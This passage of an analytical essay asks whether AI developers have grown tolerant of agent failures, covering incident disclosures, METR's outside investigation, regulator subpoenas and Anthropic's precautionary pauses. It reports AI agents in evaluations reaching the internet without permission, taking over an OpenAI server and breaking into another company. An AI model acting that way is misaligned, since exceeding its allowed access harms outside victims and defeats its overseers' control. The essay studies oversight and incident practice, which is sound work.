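### Outside scrutiny and regulators

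The main evidence against rising tolerance is that companies have published embarrassing information and accepted burdensome restrictions. OpenAI's technical report includes the June 27 decision, which makes the company look worse than the intrusion alone would. But OpenAI disclosed the facts in stages. In its first disclosure, a July 21 post (OpenAI, 2026), the company said its security team had discovered the activity internally but did not mention the warnings in May and June. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described outside pressure for a fuller account. OpenAI promised one and published it on August 26. The security expert Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, considered the first announcement more publicity than admission. The later report makes that criticism less persuasive for OpenAI's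 response as a whole.

METR, an outside investigator, examined what the agents did in July, but its scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. METR's investigation is therefore much better evidence about the agents' behavior than about whether OpenAI's staff had become too tolerant of it.

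Anthropic's decisions are stronger evidence against normalization. In October 2026, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding unintended actions on real websites, even though it considered their impact minimal. A company that had grown used to such failures would probably have ignored them. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Both decisions slowed the company's work, but regulators and the public were already paying close attention when it made them.

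US states were the first governments to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. In October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. These steps show that governments are unwilling to leave the response entirely to developers. They are not findings of wrongdoing, and they came too late to explain how the companies behaved before July.

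### Tolerance or ordinary learning

In the public cases, more severe failures mostly led to stronger corrections. Microsoft shortened chats, Replit changed how its product stored data, and OpenAI shut down a model and paused important training. The comparison is rough because the companies and products differ, but it gives little support to the idea that people now tolerate serious harm.

In July, OpenAI resumed evaluations within two days after agents took over one of its own servers. When agents later broke into another company, it stopped the evaluation altogether and paused training. OpenAI had learned much more by then, which supports learning as the explanation for the stronger response. But the second incident also had an outside victim and caused a public scandal, and even an organization with badly eroded standards may react strongly to those. For example, NASA made extensive changes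 after the Challenger disaster but still lost Columbia.

Responses to near misses are therefore more informative than responses to disasters. The June 27 decision supports the tolerance reading, while Anthropic's suspension of internet access supports the learning reading. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default gave agents more freedom, but by Barkett and colleagues' test it is also closer to learning, because the company had evidence that automatic checks caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

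A few public examples can't show which kind of response is typical. To find out, companies would need to keep a dated record of every serious warning, including those that caused no harm. Each entry would include how severe staff judged the warning to be at the time, what they decided and why. Suppose a company stopped eight of the first ten runs in which agents reached the internet without permission, but only two of the next ten. The change would be normalization if staff justified it by noting that nothing bad had happened before, but learning if they had tested a new barrier and shown that it contained the agents.

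The records should also include the written limits for stopping a run, every exception to them, and every postponed repair. Before Columbia flew, NASA's own documents showed that it had postponed its deadline for fixing the foam problem. Testing each fix before a restart, and counting similar failures per run afterward, would show whether the fix worked or agents had just been lucky.

Outsiders would need access to these records, because the people who made a decision may not notice that their standards have changed. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyze their training data. That would help explain why agents misbehave,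 but judging how much misbehavior developers tolerate would also require internal messages and interviews with the staff who decided to let a run continue.
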